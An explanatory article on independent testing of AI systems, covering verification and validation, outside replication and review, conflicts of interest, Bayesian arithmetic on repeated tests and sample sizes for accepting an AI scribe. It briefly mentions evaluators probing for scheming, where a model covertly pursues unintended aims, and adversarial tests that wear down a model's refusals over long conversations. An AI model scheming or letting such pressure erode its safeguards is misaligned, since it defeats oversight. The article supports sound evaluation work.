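# Independent testing of AI systems: acceptance tests by outside experts and checks on developers' own results

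## What it means to have outsiders test an AI system

Independent testing of an AI system is done by people who did not build the system and do not answer to those who did. For example, Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, but independent testing found an accuracy of 53 percent on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss, according to a complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2025.

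Workado settled, and the FTC's final order forbids it to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The order does not require that evidence to come from outside the company, so a future buyer would still have to judge what evidence supports the seller's figure.

The developer, meaning the organisation that built a system, usually tests it first using its own staff, which is called internal testing. An outside tester is a person or organisation, not employed by the developer, that tests the system or reviews the developer's test results. Outside testers vary in their independence, meaning their freedom from the developer's control over the method, pay, staffing and published conclusions. An outside consultancy has very little independence if the developer commissions its report, sets its scope and edits it.

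An acceptance test checks a system against criteria fixed in advance, and the result determines whether the system goes into use. The test can err by false acceptance, passing a system that should fail, or by false rejection, failing one that should pass. Testers often rely on a held-out test set, cases they keep from the developer so that nobody can fit the system to them.

In much testing of products before purchase, the results do not decide which products are approved. Ontario's public purchasing agency approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, tools that draft a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), evaluators had noted inaccuracies in the notes from most of the approved systems, and 11 of the 20 vendors had submitted no third-party audit report or security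 certification. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports that when staff of the health ministry and the agency Ontario Health tested the products, all 20 showed at least one problem and 45 percent fabricated content. Accuracy carried limited weight in the scoring, so the faults found by these evaluators, who were independent of the vendors, did not determine which vendors were approved.

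### Verification and validation

To judge whether a product works, engineers use verification, which checks that it matches its specification, and validation, which checks that it is fit for the purpose its users have in mind. NASA's *IV&V Overview* phrases these as "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?"

A system can meet its specification without working for the people who use it. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the FTC alleges that the model behind Workado's detector had learned to classify only academic writing accurately, while customers were submitting marketing content. A test on student essays might verify such a model against a specification for essays, but it would be almost useless to someone who checks advertising copy.

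In medicine, external validation means testing a model on patients or hospitals whose data were not used to build it. A developer can validate its own product this way, so the term doesn't imply that an outsider took part.

### Three things an outsider can do

An outsider can run the test that decides whether a system is accepted, repeat a test the developer ran, or review the developer's methods and reasoning without running any tests. "Third-party testing" may refer to any of these, so a buyer who reads the phrase in a brochure should ask which one took place.

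In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of companies that build the most capable AI models, sorts outside work into three functions it serves for the developer. In confirmation, outsiders examine how the developer carried out its own assessments and whether the conclusions follow. The Forum divides this work into replication, methodology review and holistic review. In robustness work, outsiders test the developer's safety claims with different methods, which they usually choose themselves. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

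Replication means running the developer's own test again to see whether the result recurs. Outsiders rarely rerun everything, concentrating instead on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. For example, they might rerun the tests behind a developer's report that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research. To rerun a test faithfully, the tester needs both the questions and the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model carries out a task. Item-level results, which give the outcome on each test case rather than the overall score, let the tester see exactly where two runs differ. Replication can expose programming mistakes in the original test, biases in the scoring, or a model whose answers change with trivial differences in wording.

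In a methodology review, reviewers judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, without running it again. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises in cybersecurity, where the contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A reviewer would ask whether success there reflects a real ability to attack computers or only skill at puzzles. In one real case, Ontario planned to check citizens' identities online by facial recognition, and its Auditor General found that the sample in the vendor's test report was too small and did not represent the province's population, which a careful reader could find from the report without using the software.

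In a holistic review, outside experts examine the whole argument from test results to a conclusion about safety. Suppose a developer concludes that its model could not meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, because the model did badly on questions about laboratory procedure. A reviewer would ask how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, and whether the conclusion still holds for a user with laboratory training. Common errors at this stage include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and assuming that attackers will not think of simple ways around a safeguard.

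The Forum puts open-ended assessments and adversarial testing under robustness. In an open-ended assessment, the outsiders bring their own tests. METR, a research organisation, has its own tasks for measuring how well models carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In adversarial testing, the outsiders try to defeat the safeguards, for instance through a long conversation that gradually wears down a model's refusals. The 53 percent figure for Workado's detector came from a similar but much simpler exercise, a fresh test on general-purpose text.

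These forms of work differ in the access they require and in the faults they leave undetected.

| Form of outside work | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules | Faults in the design of the test, which a faithful rerun reproduces |
| Methodology review | Test specifications, scoring rules and statistical methods | Errors that appear only when someone runs the test |
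| Holistic review | The safety claims, the evidence for them and the thresholds for a decision | Differences between the documents and the system in operation |
| Open-ended assessment | A representative version of the model, sometimes one with limited safety training | Whatever the tester's own methods overlook |
| Adversarial testing | A model with its safeguards in place and a list of known weaknesses | Attacks that people discover only after release |

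The table omits supplementation because it provides outside labour more than an outside check. A biosecurity specialist who designs a test for a developer's internal use may greatly improve that test, but the developer still runs the assessment and draws the conclusions.

The Forum's scheme also has no category that exactly fits an outsider who runs the deciding test. Robustness work comes closest because the outsider chooses the method, but the developer still makes the decision after receiving the findings. This gap is unsurprising, since the scheme describes practice among the Forum's own member companies. Even embedded assessments, which give outsiders staff-like access to a developer's systems, people and documents, can leave the decision with the developer. For a deciding test, a buyer or regulator normally has to set the criteria and arrange the test, unless the law already requires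 the developer to submit to one.

### Independent checks in older engineering

Engineers worked out much of this for critical software, calling it independent verification and validation. The engineering association IEEE (2024) maintains a standard for verification and validation, IEEE 1012, and NASA uses IEEE's definition of independence, which has technical, managerial and financial parts. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains the same three parts. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem, using their own tools where practical. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the development project does not control the budget for the check, which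 it could otherwise underfund. On the Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one of its laboratories write the software and a separate one check it. However, the Air Force told the National Research Council that the further a checking team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to arrive.

*Title 10—Armed Forces* of the United States Code bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed operational testing. A separate Director approves the test plan, then reports to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and the weapon effective. The contractor's employees may help conduct the test only in roles they would also fill in combat, and simulation or paperwork alone does not count as operational testing.

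That legal position has not protected the office from job cuts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists 89 civilian posts there in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Remaining staff told the GAO they now oversaw more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

### Why AI systems are harder to accept than ordinary software

In a conventional acceptance test, the tester writes down the correct output for each input, runs the program and compares the results. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC explain in *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report on testing AI, that this procedure is hard to apply to AI systems because they can be complex and poorly specified, and may give different outputs for the same input.

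Language models often produce different outputs from the same input because the software commonly picks each successive word partly at random. A single run is therefore only a sample of what the system does. Suppose a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time. Over 100 independent runs, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points, so two honest testers could easily report 87 and 93 percent. With a pass mark of 90, the first would reject the system and the second would accept it. When an outsider tries to replicate a developer's result, a difference of a few points may likewise be due to chance alone. The Frontier Model Forum counts this variability among the unavoidable limits of replication.

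The standards bodies regard the test oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI. Testers find it hard to determine the expected result, and therefore whether the system has passed. They can check a detector of AI-written text against a right answer, because somebody knows who or what wrote each sample. But two competent doctors may disagree about whether a remark omitted from a clinical note mattered, and nobody can list in advance everything that a good note should contain. A thin specification also weakens verification, because there is little to check the product against, so testers have to rely more on validation.

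Testers who lack a list of right answers can still look for inconsistencies in a system's outputs. In back-to-back testing, they run a second version of the system, perhaps one from another team, and compare the two sets of outputs. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way whose effect on the output they can predict, such as rephrasing a question without altering its meaning, and check whether the output matches the prediction. Neither method can catch an error that affects both of the compared outputs in the same way.

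Test results can also become outdated. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on verification and validation, covers systems that change in use through software updates, improved algorithms or new data. A system's surroundings can change even when the system does not. For instance, developers have tested self-driving cars on roads full of human drivers, but those conditions are disappearing as more automated cars join the traffic. Drift, a change in a model's behaviour over time, usually makes its predictions less accurate.

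An acceptance applies to one version of a system, in one harness and for one use. If the developer replaces the model behind a product during the outside test, the report may describe a system that customers can no longer buy.

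## The argument for outside testers and the argument for insiders

An AI system needs a new test after every substantial update. The developer's own staff can start one the same day, while an outsider first needs a contract, access and time to learn the system. People who favour outside testing think it is worth the wait because the developer gains from a pass and can choose which results to report. They add that the developer shares the blind spots of those who built the system and cannot convince others by its word alone. People who favour internal testing reply that insiders know the system, see it earlier and more often, can fix what they find, and expose fewer secrets.

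### The case for outsiders

A developer that passes its own product can sell it sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that must judge whether a model is too risky to release while they compete on capability, speed and market position. This puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even if nobody falsifies a score, a team with a deadline may stop testing after the first clean run or dismiss an ambiguous failure as a bug in the test.

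The developer also loses from a false acceptance, since it may have to pay for repairs, refunds and lawsuits. This gives it a good reason to test honestly, but the incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice. A doctor will soon complain about an AI scribe that crashes, but may never notice that a note left out a symptom. The incentive is also weak when the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, such as a job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects. The conflict of interest is therefore most serious for hidden faults and for harms to third parties.

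Selective reporting can mislead buyers even if every published figure is accurate. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of that gain is luck, because the highest of ten noisy scores usually overstates the model's ability. Testing many variants can therefore improve a company's ranking even when the variants are identical.

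An outside organisation ran that leaderboard, so outside testing doesn't prevent selective reporting if the developer still decides what to publish. A developer could also do much to solve the problem alone by announcing its tests in advance and publishing every result. But readers would still have to trust that there were no unannounced tests, which only someone with access to the company's records could check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download), only 8 of which include any third-party evaluation.

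Even a developer with no wish to deceive can have blind spots, because people tend to test for the failures they thought of while building. If Workado's staff had tested their detector only on academic writing, for instance, they would have missed its weakness on other text. Brundage and colleagues also point to the risk of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. They note that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety issues before release, which the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outsiders find problems, although the developers' own staff might have found some of them with more time.

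However, outsiders may have the same blind spots as insiders. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and opinions about which risks matter. An evaluator from that circle might examine the code afresh but think of no risks that the developers hadn't already considered.

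The argument from credibility holds even if the developer is unbiased and competent. Suppose a developer tests its system carefully and reports the result honestly. A careless rival can publish the same claim at much lower cost, and buyers cannot tell the two apart. Brundage and colleagues warn that such a market puts responsible developers at a disadvantage, because they bear the cost of safety without getting credit for it. Better internal testing can't solve this problem, but an outside report can if the tester would have failed the rival's system.

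Credibility matters only when someone else has to rely on the result. A developer deciding whether to delay its own launch needs an accurate test but doesn't have to convince anyone. Readers of an outside report must also trust the outsider. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck uses "evidence-laundering", which isn't meant as an insult, to describe assessments whose conclusions rest on facts that the report leaves out. If an assessor relies on private facts to conclude that things look fine, the public gains a second opinion but cannot check it.

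### The case for insiders

Insiders know how the developer trained the system, where earlier versions failed and which tools it works best with. This knowledge matters a lot for elicitation, because a tester who prompts a model badly may wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, suspects that when risks are greatest, outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts. The company would report the rest for outsiders to analyse.

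But outsiders know less partly because developers choose to limit what they see. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results on very short timelines. Developers can also choose to give more access. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators from the consultancy Accenture will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training and speak directly to staff. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish developing an evaluation from conducting it, though the boundary is sometimes unclear. Insiders could therefore write a test that requires deep knowledge of the system, and outsiders could run it.

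Insiders can also test during training and after every change, when faults are easier to fix. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose deep outside assessments at intervals, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. This seems sensible, since few buyers need an outside verdict on every minor version. The prospect of an outside review may also encourage developers to invest in safeguards earlier.

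Internal testers have the advantage of working alongside the people who can repair the faults they find. However, NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) explains that the effect of an internal evaluation depends on how staff communicate it within the organisation and how much managers care. NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. BSA, a software trade group, told the agency that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems if they had to publish their internal assessments. This is a fair reason to keep some internal reviews private, although buyers can't be reassured by reviews that nobody outside the company can read.

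A team that can repair the system and see the test cases may fix it only for those cases. An outsider can more easily keep a test set hidden from the team. Outsiders can also report faults to the developer for repair, as the government testers did.

Finally, internal testing exposes fewer secrets. The Frontier Model Forum warns that exact replication may be infeasible if it would reveal sensitive techniques or depends on infrastructure that the company cannot securely share. This is a serious problem for tests that involve biological weapons, for example. Still, companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential acquirers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. Kalkar and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and controlled computing environments that limit copying, so long as these don't let the company withhold necessary evidence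 or suppress findings.

Secure access may sometimes be impossible. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, told NTIA that in that case internal evaluations are necessary, but that the developer should state publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tests, and what it would do if it found them.

### How much a second test adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough idea of what each argument is worth. Suppose 10 percent of systems are unsafe, and a test passes 30 percent of unsafe systems and 95 percent of safe ones. The chance that a system is unsafe, given that it passed, is the share of all systems that are unsafe and pass, divided by the share of all systems that pass:

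(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.030 ÷ 0.885 = 3.4 percent

One pass therefore cuts the risk from 10 percent to 3.4 percent. Now suppose that the system passes a second, equally good test whose errors are independent of the first, so that fooling one test makes an unsafe system no more likely to fool the other. The calculation becomes:

(0.10 × 0.30²) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30² + 0.90 × 0.95²) = 0.009 ÷ 0.821 = 1.1 percent

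If the second test resembles the first, the same kinds of unsafe system will tend to fool both. Suppose that unsafe systems that passed the first test pass the second 80 percent of the time, while safe systems still pass each test independently:

(0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95²) = 0.024 ÷ 0.836 = 2.9 percent

The second test has now achieved very little. Selective reporting does more damage. Suppose the developer runs three independent tests and announces a pass if it gets at least one. An unsafe system fails all three with probability 0.70³, or 0.343, so it gets its pass with probability 0.657. A safe system nearly always gets one. The buyer hears only that the system passed, and the chance that it is unsafe is:

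(0.10 × 0.657) ÷ (0.10 × 0.657 + 0.90 × 0.9999) = 0.066 ÷ 0.966 = 6.8 percent

The table gives the same results for 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe.

| What happened | Unsafe systems that get through | Safe systems that get through | Chance that a system that got through is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, passed | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Two tests with independent errors, both passed | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
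| Two similar tests, both passed | 24 | 812 | 2.9% |
| Three independent tests, at least one passed, failures hidden | 66 | 900 | 6.8% |

If a developer runs three tests and hides any failures, a reported pass leaves twice the risk that the system is unsafe as a pass on a single, honestly reported test. The buyer would learn far more from seeing all three results. Three passes would put the chance that the system is unsafe at 0.3 percent, while one pass and two failures would put it at 87 percent.

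These calculations do not depend on who employs the tester. An outsider who reruns the developer's questions with the developer's harness could easily leave the buyer at 2.9 percent, while a separate internal team using a different method might get much closer to 1.1 percent. Using an outside tester helps to the extent that it leads to different methods and full reporting.

Full independence of errors is also hard to achieve. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a software engineering experiment by Knight and Leveson. Twenty-seven versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone.

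Ghanem and Al-Bander express the problem as a formula. If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 0.30, the example of the similar tests corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of them provide at most as much information as two independent ones.

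They then apply such reasoning to audits of an AI agent that checks invoices, where the auditors use AI tools themselves. In three of the model's four classes of fault, an outside firm whose tools come from the same model family as the agent catches and reports 8.9 percent of the faults that the agent missed. An internal team with different tools catches and reports 52 to 60 percent across all four classes. The outside firm does better only when someone has rewritten the agent's log, with 90 percent against the internal team's 60, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that outsiders are more likely to report what they find. They chose the inputs rather than measuring them, so the figures illustrate how shared tools can cancel the benefit of a separate employer but don't show how often this happens.

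### How an outsider can be as biased as an insider

In the example, we assumed that the outsider's test is as strict as the insider's. A developer can undermine this by choosing a lenient tester, even if every tester reports its honest opinion. Suppose half of all outside firms are strict and pass 10 percent of unsafe systems, while the other half are lenient and pass 50 percent. A firm picked at random passes 30 percent on average, as before. But if developers always hire lenient firms, a system that passes has a 5.5 percent chance of being unsafe, instead of 3.4 percent.

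Payment gives the tester a reason to be lenient. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, when Anthropic chose it as an evaluator. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. Accenture therefore has a valuable business relationship to protect, though this doesn't show that its findings will be biased. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the same day as Anthropic's announcement, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company.

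A tester who takes no money may still depend on the developer for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. This pressure can work without an explicit threat, because a tester who hopes to be invited back can guess which findings would be unwelcome. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who gets a lucrative job offer from the company during the evaluation and also worries about future invitations.

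How much this matters depends on what the tester stands to lose. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, says that many assessment organisations are small and so risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess. Buck says that Redwood Research, by contrast, could survive losing its official relationships with AI developers. When researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditors reported more truthfully, which suggests that such incentives matter.

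The developer can also influence the result by narrowing the scope of the evaluation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that a September 2026 White House accord calls on AI developers to bring in outside assessors but does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The gap Desai describes is real, though she has a commercial interest in stricter standards because her firm sells accredited assessments.

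Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce these pressures without removing every source of bias. Kalkar and colleagues point out that professional commitments and expectations can affect which evidence even well-meaning experts notice and pursue. Forensic scientists had to develop safeguards for this reason. Evaluators who admire the developer, or are convinced that its models are dangerous, might therefore need checks on their work even if a neutral fund pays for it.

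### The positions of NTIA and the industry

NTIA considers both kinds of testing important. It regards self-assessment as a common starting point for independent evaluation. In March 2024 it judged internal evaluations to be more mature and robust than independent ones, citing comments largely from business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce. But it concluded that self-assessments "are unlikely to be sufficient", because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be and because independent evaluation has proven necessary in other fields.

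The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says outside assessments complement internal safety work rather than replace it. It considers them most useful when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, when a safeguard is new, or when a test requires specialised or classified knowledge that the company lacks.

These positions are compatible, since NTIA doesn't propose to abolish internal testing and the Forum doesn't claim that internal testing is always enough. They differ more over how much discretion the developer should have. The Forum describes developers as engaging outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the choice to the company. NTIA treats independent evaluation as an essential check on management's assessments, and such a check is less useful if management can decide when it happens.

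Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers set the criteria based on how severe and reversible the potential harm is, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether existing oversight is adequate. Under this approach, a company that uses a model to draft emails might rely on the developer's tests, while one that uses it to screen job applicants might need an outside evaluation. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that such requirements can fail if lawmakers write them badly. For instance, New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

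## How an independent acceptance test is designed and run

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an AI scribe and hires an outside firm to test whether it is good enough. The group and the firm have to settle most of the test before anyone runs the software, including what doctors will use the scribe for, what counts as a failure, and how many failures are acceptable. They also need help from the developer, which knows the product best. But the developer benefits if the scribe passes, so they have to use its knowledge without letting it control the result.

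### The intended use and the claim

The hospital should start with a claim that a test could prove false. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing, gives guidance for outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises testers to decide why they are testing, define exactly what they are measuring, and then check that the test measures it.

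The claim "the notes are accurate" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that fewer than 1 percent of notes from English-language consultations at the group's clinics omit a medicine or dose or get one wrong. This specifies the setting, the failure and the limit. The hospital would need separate claims for other languages and for other errors, such as a missing symptom.

The hospital should choose which claim to test because it knows its patients and will have to deal with the AI scribe's mistakes. A developer would tend to choose a claim that suits its product. The developer should still disclose known weaknesses, such as never having tried the scribe on consultations with an interpreter. The outside firm should object to any claim it can't test.

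Buyers of the same product may need different claims tested. The International Network gives the example of a hiring tool. One company might care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones, so the same tool could pass one company's test and fail the other's.

### The pass criteria

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes acceptance tests in *RAI Acceptance Testing* as a contract between the customer and the development team. *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends that everyone involved, including the business owner, users, developers and risk staff, agree on the criteria before testing begins. The developer can safely take part as long as it sees the criteria but not the test cases. It might point out, for example, that nobody has specified whether using a brand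 name instead of a generic one counts as an error.

The hospital should have the final say on the limit, since an acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does and how often a doctor would catch it. FINOS observes that teams usually aim for a 100 percent pass rate with ordinary software, but that a lower rate is likely to be acceptable for applications built on language models. The outside firm should work out how many trials the limit requires.

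Everyone should fix the criteria before seeing any results. Once the hospital's managers know that the scribe failed four times, they can easily find reasons why four is acceptable, especially if they have already announced the purchase. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2024, describes a strict version of this practice called preregistration. AISI's staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. The draft covers the tasks, scoring and analysis but leaves the final prompts open, because testers can't choose those well until they have tried the model. Preregistration also saves time when a developer allows only a short period for testing.

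### The number of trials

Suppose the hospital wants 95 percent confidence that the scribe's failure rate is below 1 percent. In each trial, the scribe writes a note on one consultation and the firm checks it. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. The firm needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

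n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

The firm therefore needs 299 trials, and the scribe has to get through all of them without a failure.

Here a false acceptance means passing a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit. This plan keeps the chance of passing any such system to 5 percent or less. The chance that a system is bad given that it passed can be different, because it also depends on how common bad systems are, as in the earlier calculations with Bayes' rule.

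A false rejection is much more likely under this plan. Suppose the scribe's true failure rate is 0.2 percent, one-fifth of the hospital's limit. It would get through 299 trials without a failure with probability 0.998²⁹⁹, or 55 percent, so the hospital would wrongly reject it about 45 percent of the time.

The hospital can reduce this risk by allowing a failure and running more trials. With one failure allowed, the firm needs 473 trials to give the same protection against false acceptance, and the chance of wrongly rejecting the good scribe falls to 24 percent. The table also includes a plan that allows two failures and a scribe that fails 0.5 percent of the time.

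| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of rejecting a system that fails 0.2% of the time | Chance of rejecting a system that fails 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 45% | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 24% | 68% |
| 2 | 628 | 13% | 61% |

A product that is only twice as good as the limit requires will therefore probably fail all of these tests. The extra trials do little to protect the hospital from a bad scribe, but they make the hospital less likely to reject a good one. A hospital with several good products to choose from might settle for 299 trials, while one with a single candidate should probably pay for more.

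The hospital also has to choose a plan before the first trial. If the firm could run 299 trials and, after seeing one failure, extend the test to 473 and allow one failure, a scribe that fails 1 percent of the time would have a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. It could pass with no failures in the first 299 trials or with one failure in all 473.

### The version under test

In *Evaluate*, part of the *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses the term "formal testing" only for tests that are run on a fixed version of a system and whose results decide whether an agency deploys it. The developer has to identify that version, since outsiders usually can't see which version a product is running.

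A model's name alone doesn't identify the system being tested. A scribe also depends on its instructions to the model, speech recognition software, safeguards and settings, and a change to any of these could alter the notes. The International Network warns that different hosting providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save memory. It advises testers to record the provider, model version and all relevant settings. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version.

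The outside firm should keep this record itself instead of relying on the developer's word at the end. It could also run a few fixed cases at the start and end of the test to check for unannounced changes. The contract should require the developer to report any change during the test, and let the firm restart the test if the change might affect the results.

Some systems can't be frozen completely because they learn from use. The Digital Transformation Agency tells government agencies to ask the supplier whether a system learns in this way, because its behaviour could change without a new version or formal test. A buyer of such a system should treat the test result as a starting point for monitoring.

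### The held-out test set

The outside firm should choose the test cases, using realistic material from the hospital, and keep them from the developer. *Statement 26* of the Australian standard requires agencies to use different data for formal testing than for development. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (TS 42119-2, 2025) likewise defines test data as separate from the data used to train a model and the data used to choose between candidate models.

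Test cases are hard to keep secret if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer could record every question it receives. AISI has suggested that developers guarantee not to log a tester's queries. Alternatively, the developer can hand over the model. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, launched a voluntary programme in which developers submit models for testing on unpublished data in a sealed-off environment (NIST, 2026). The programme began with three tests and results from one model, so few buyers can rely on it yet. A firm that can get neither arrangement should assume its test cases are no longer secret after one use.

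The firm also has to keep its own staff from tuning the test on the cases used for the final result. If they adjust prompts or scoring rules until the results look right, they may fit the test to those particular cases. The International Network describes reporting results on the data used for tuning as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five cases for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final result. Under that split, a final set of 299 cases would require about 1,000 to 1,500 in total. But the Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a firm that tests a finished scribe could use far fewer cases because it has little to tune.

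The cases should resemble the hospital's ordinary work. If the firm picks only difficult consultations, it will learn where the scribe fails but not how often the scribe will fail in practice. It should test and report rare but dangerous situations separately. However, each separate claim needs its own trials. To show a failure rate below 1 percent in each of four languages, the firm would need at least 299 trials per language, or 1,196 altogether.

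#### Why variants of the same case count for less

Writing 299 different consultations takes a lot of work, so the firm might instead write about 30 and record each in ten versions, with different accents and background noise. The ten versions of a consultation aren't independent trials, because a scribe that confuses two similar drug names in one version will probably confuse them in others.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. For m variants of each scenario, with a correlation of ρ between their results, it is:

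design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + (9 × 0.3) = 3.7

Here we assumed a correlation of 0.3. The 299 trials then carry about as much information as 299 ÷ 3.7, or 81, independent ones. If the scribe gets through 81 independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95 percent confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/81) = 3.6 percent

A hospital that believed it had shown a failure rate below 1 percent would have shown only that the rate is below about 3.6 percent. The 3.6 percent figure is an approximation, but the difference is large enough to change the decision.

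Adding more variants would hardly help, because at this correlation 30 scenarios can never provide more information than 100 independent trials. To match 299 independent trials, the firm would need 111 scenarios with ten variants each. It would usually do better to write more scenarios and record fewer variants of each.

The same problem arises if a tester runs the same case several times. The International Network recommends repeated runs because they show how much a model's answers vary by chance, but they don't replace new cases. Testers can estimate the correlation from a pilot study or use a statistical model that allows for it. NIST applied one family of such models, generalised linear mixed models, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases this approach measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

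### The harness, tools and budget

The firm should test the scribe as doctors will use it, with the same microphones, templates and settings. If an expert rewrote the scribe's instructions to improve its notes, the test would measure a product that the hospital isn't buying.

The choice is harder for an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A harness that saves the agent's progress and retries failed steps may let it finish a task it would never complete in a simpler one. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier parts of the session and kept the important details.

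OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, recommends choosing the harness to fit the claim.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What the tester should report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have | The setup, the effort and cost, and why the setup is a fair guide to the claimed ability |
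| Safeguard: the protections withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack that such an attacker could carry out within a stated budget | The safeguards, the method of attack and the effort allowed |
| Comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared setup, the cost and the known limitations |

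A harness that doesn't suit the test's purpose can make the result misleading. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent could break into a company's network, but uses a basic harness designed for comparing models. If the agent fails, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or only needed better tools. If a tester instead compares two agents, each in a harness tuned by its own developer, the winner may be ahead because of the tuning.

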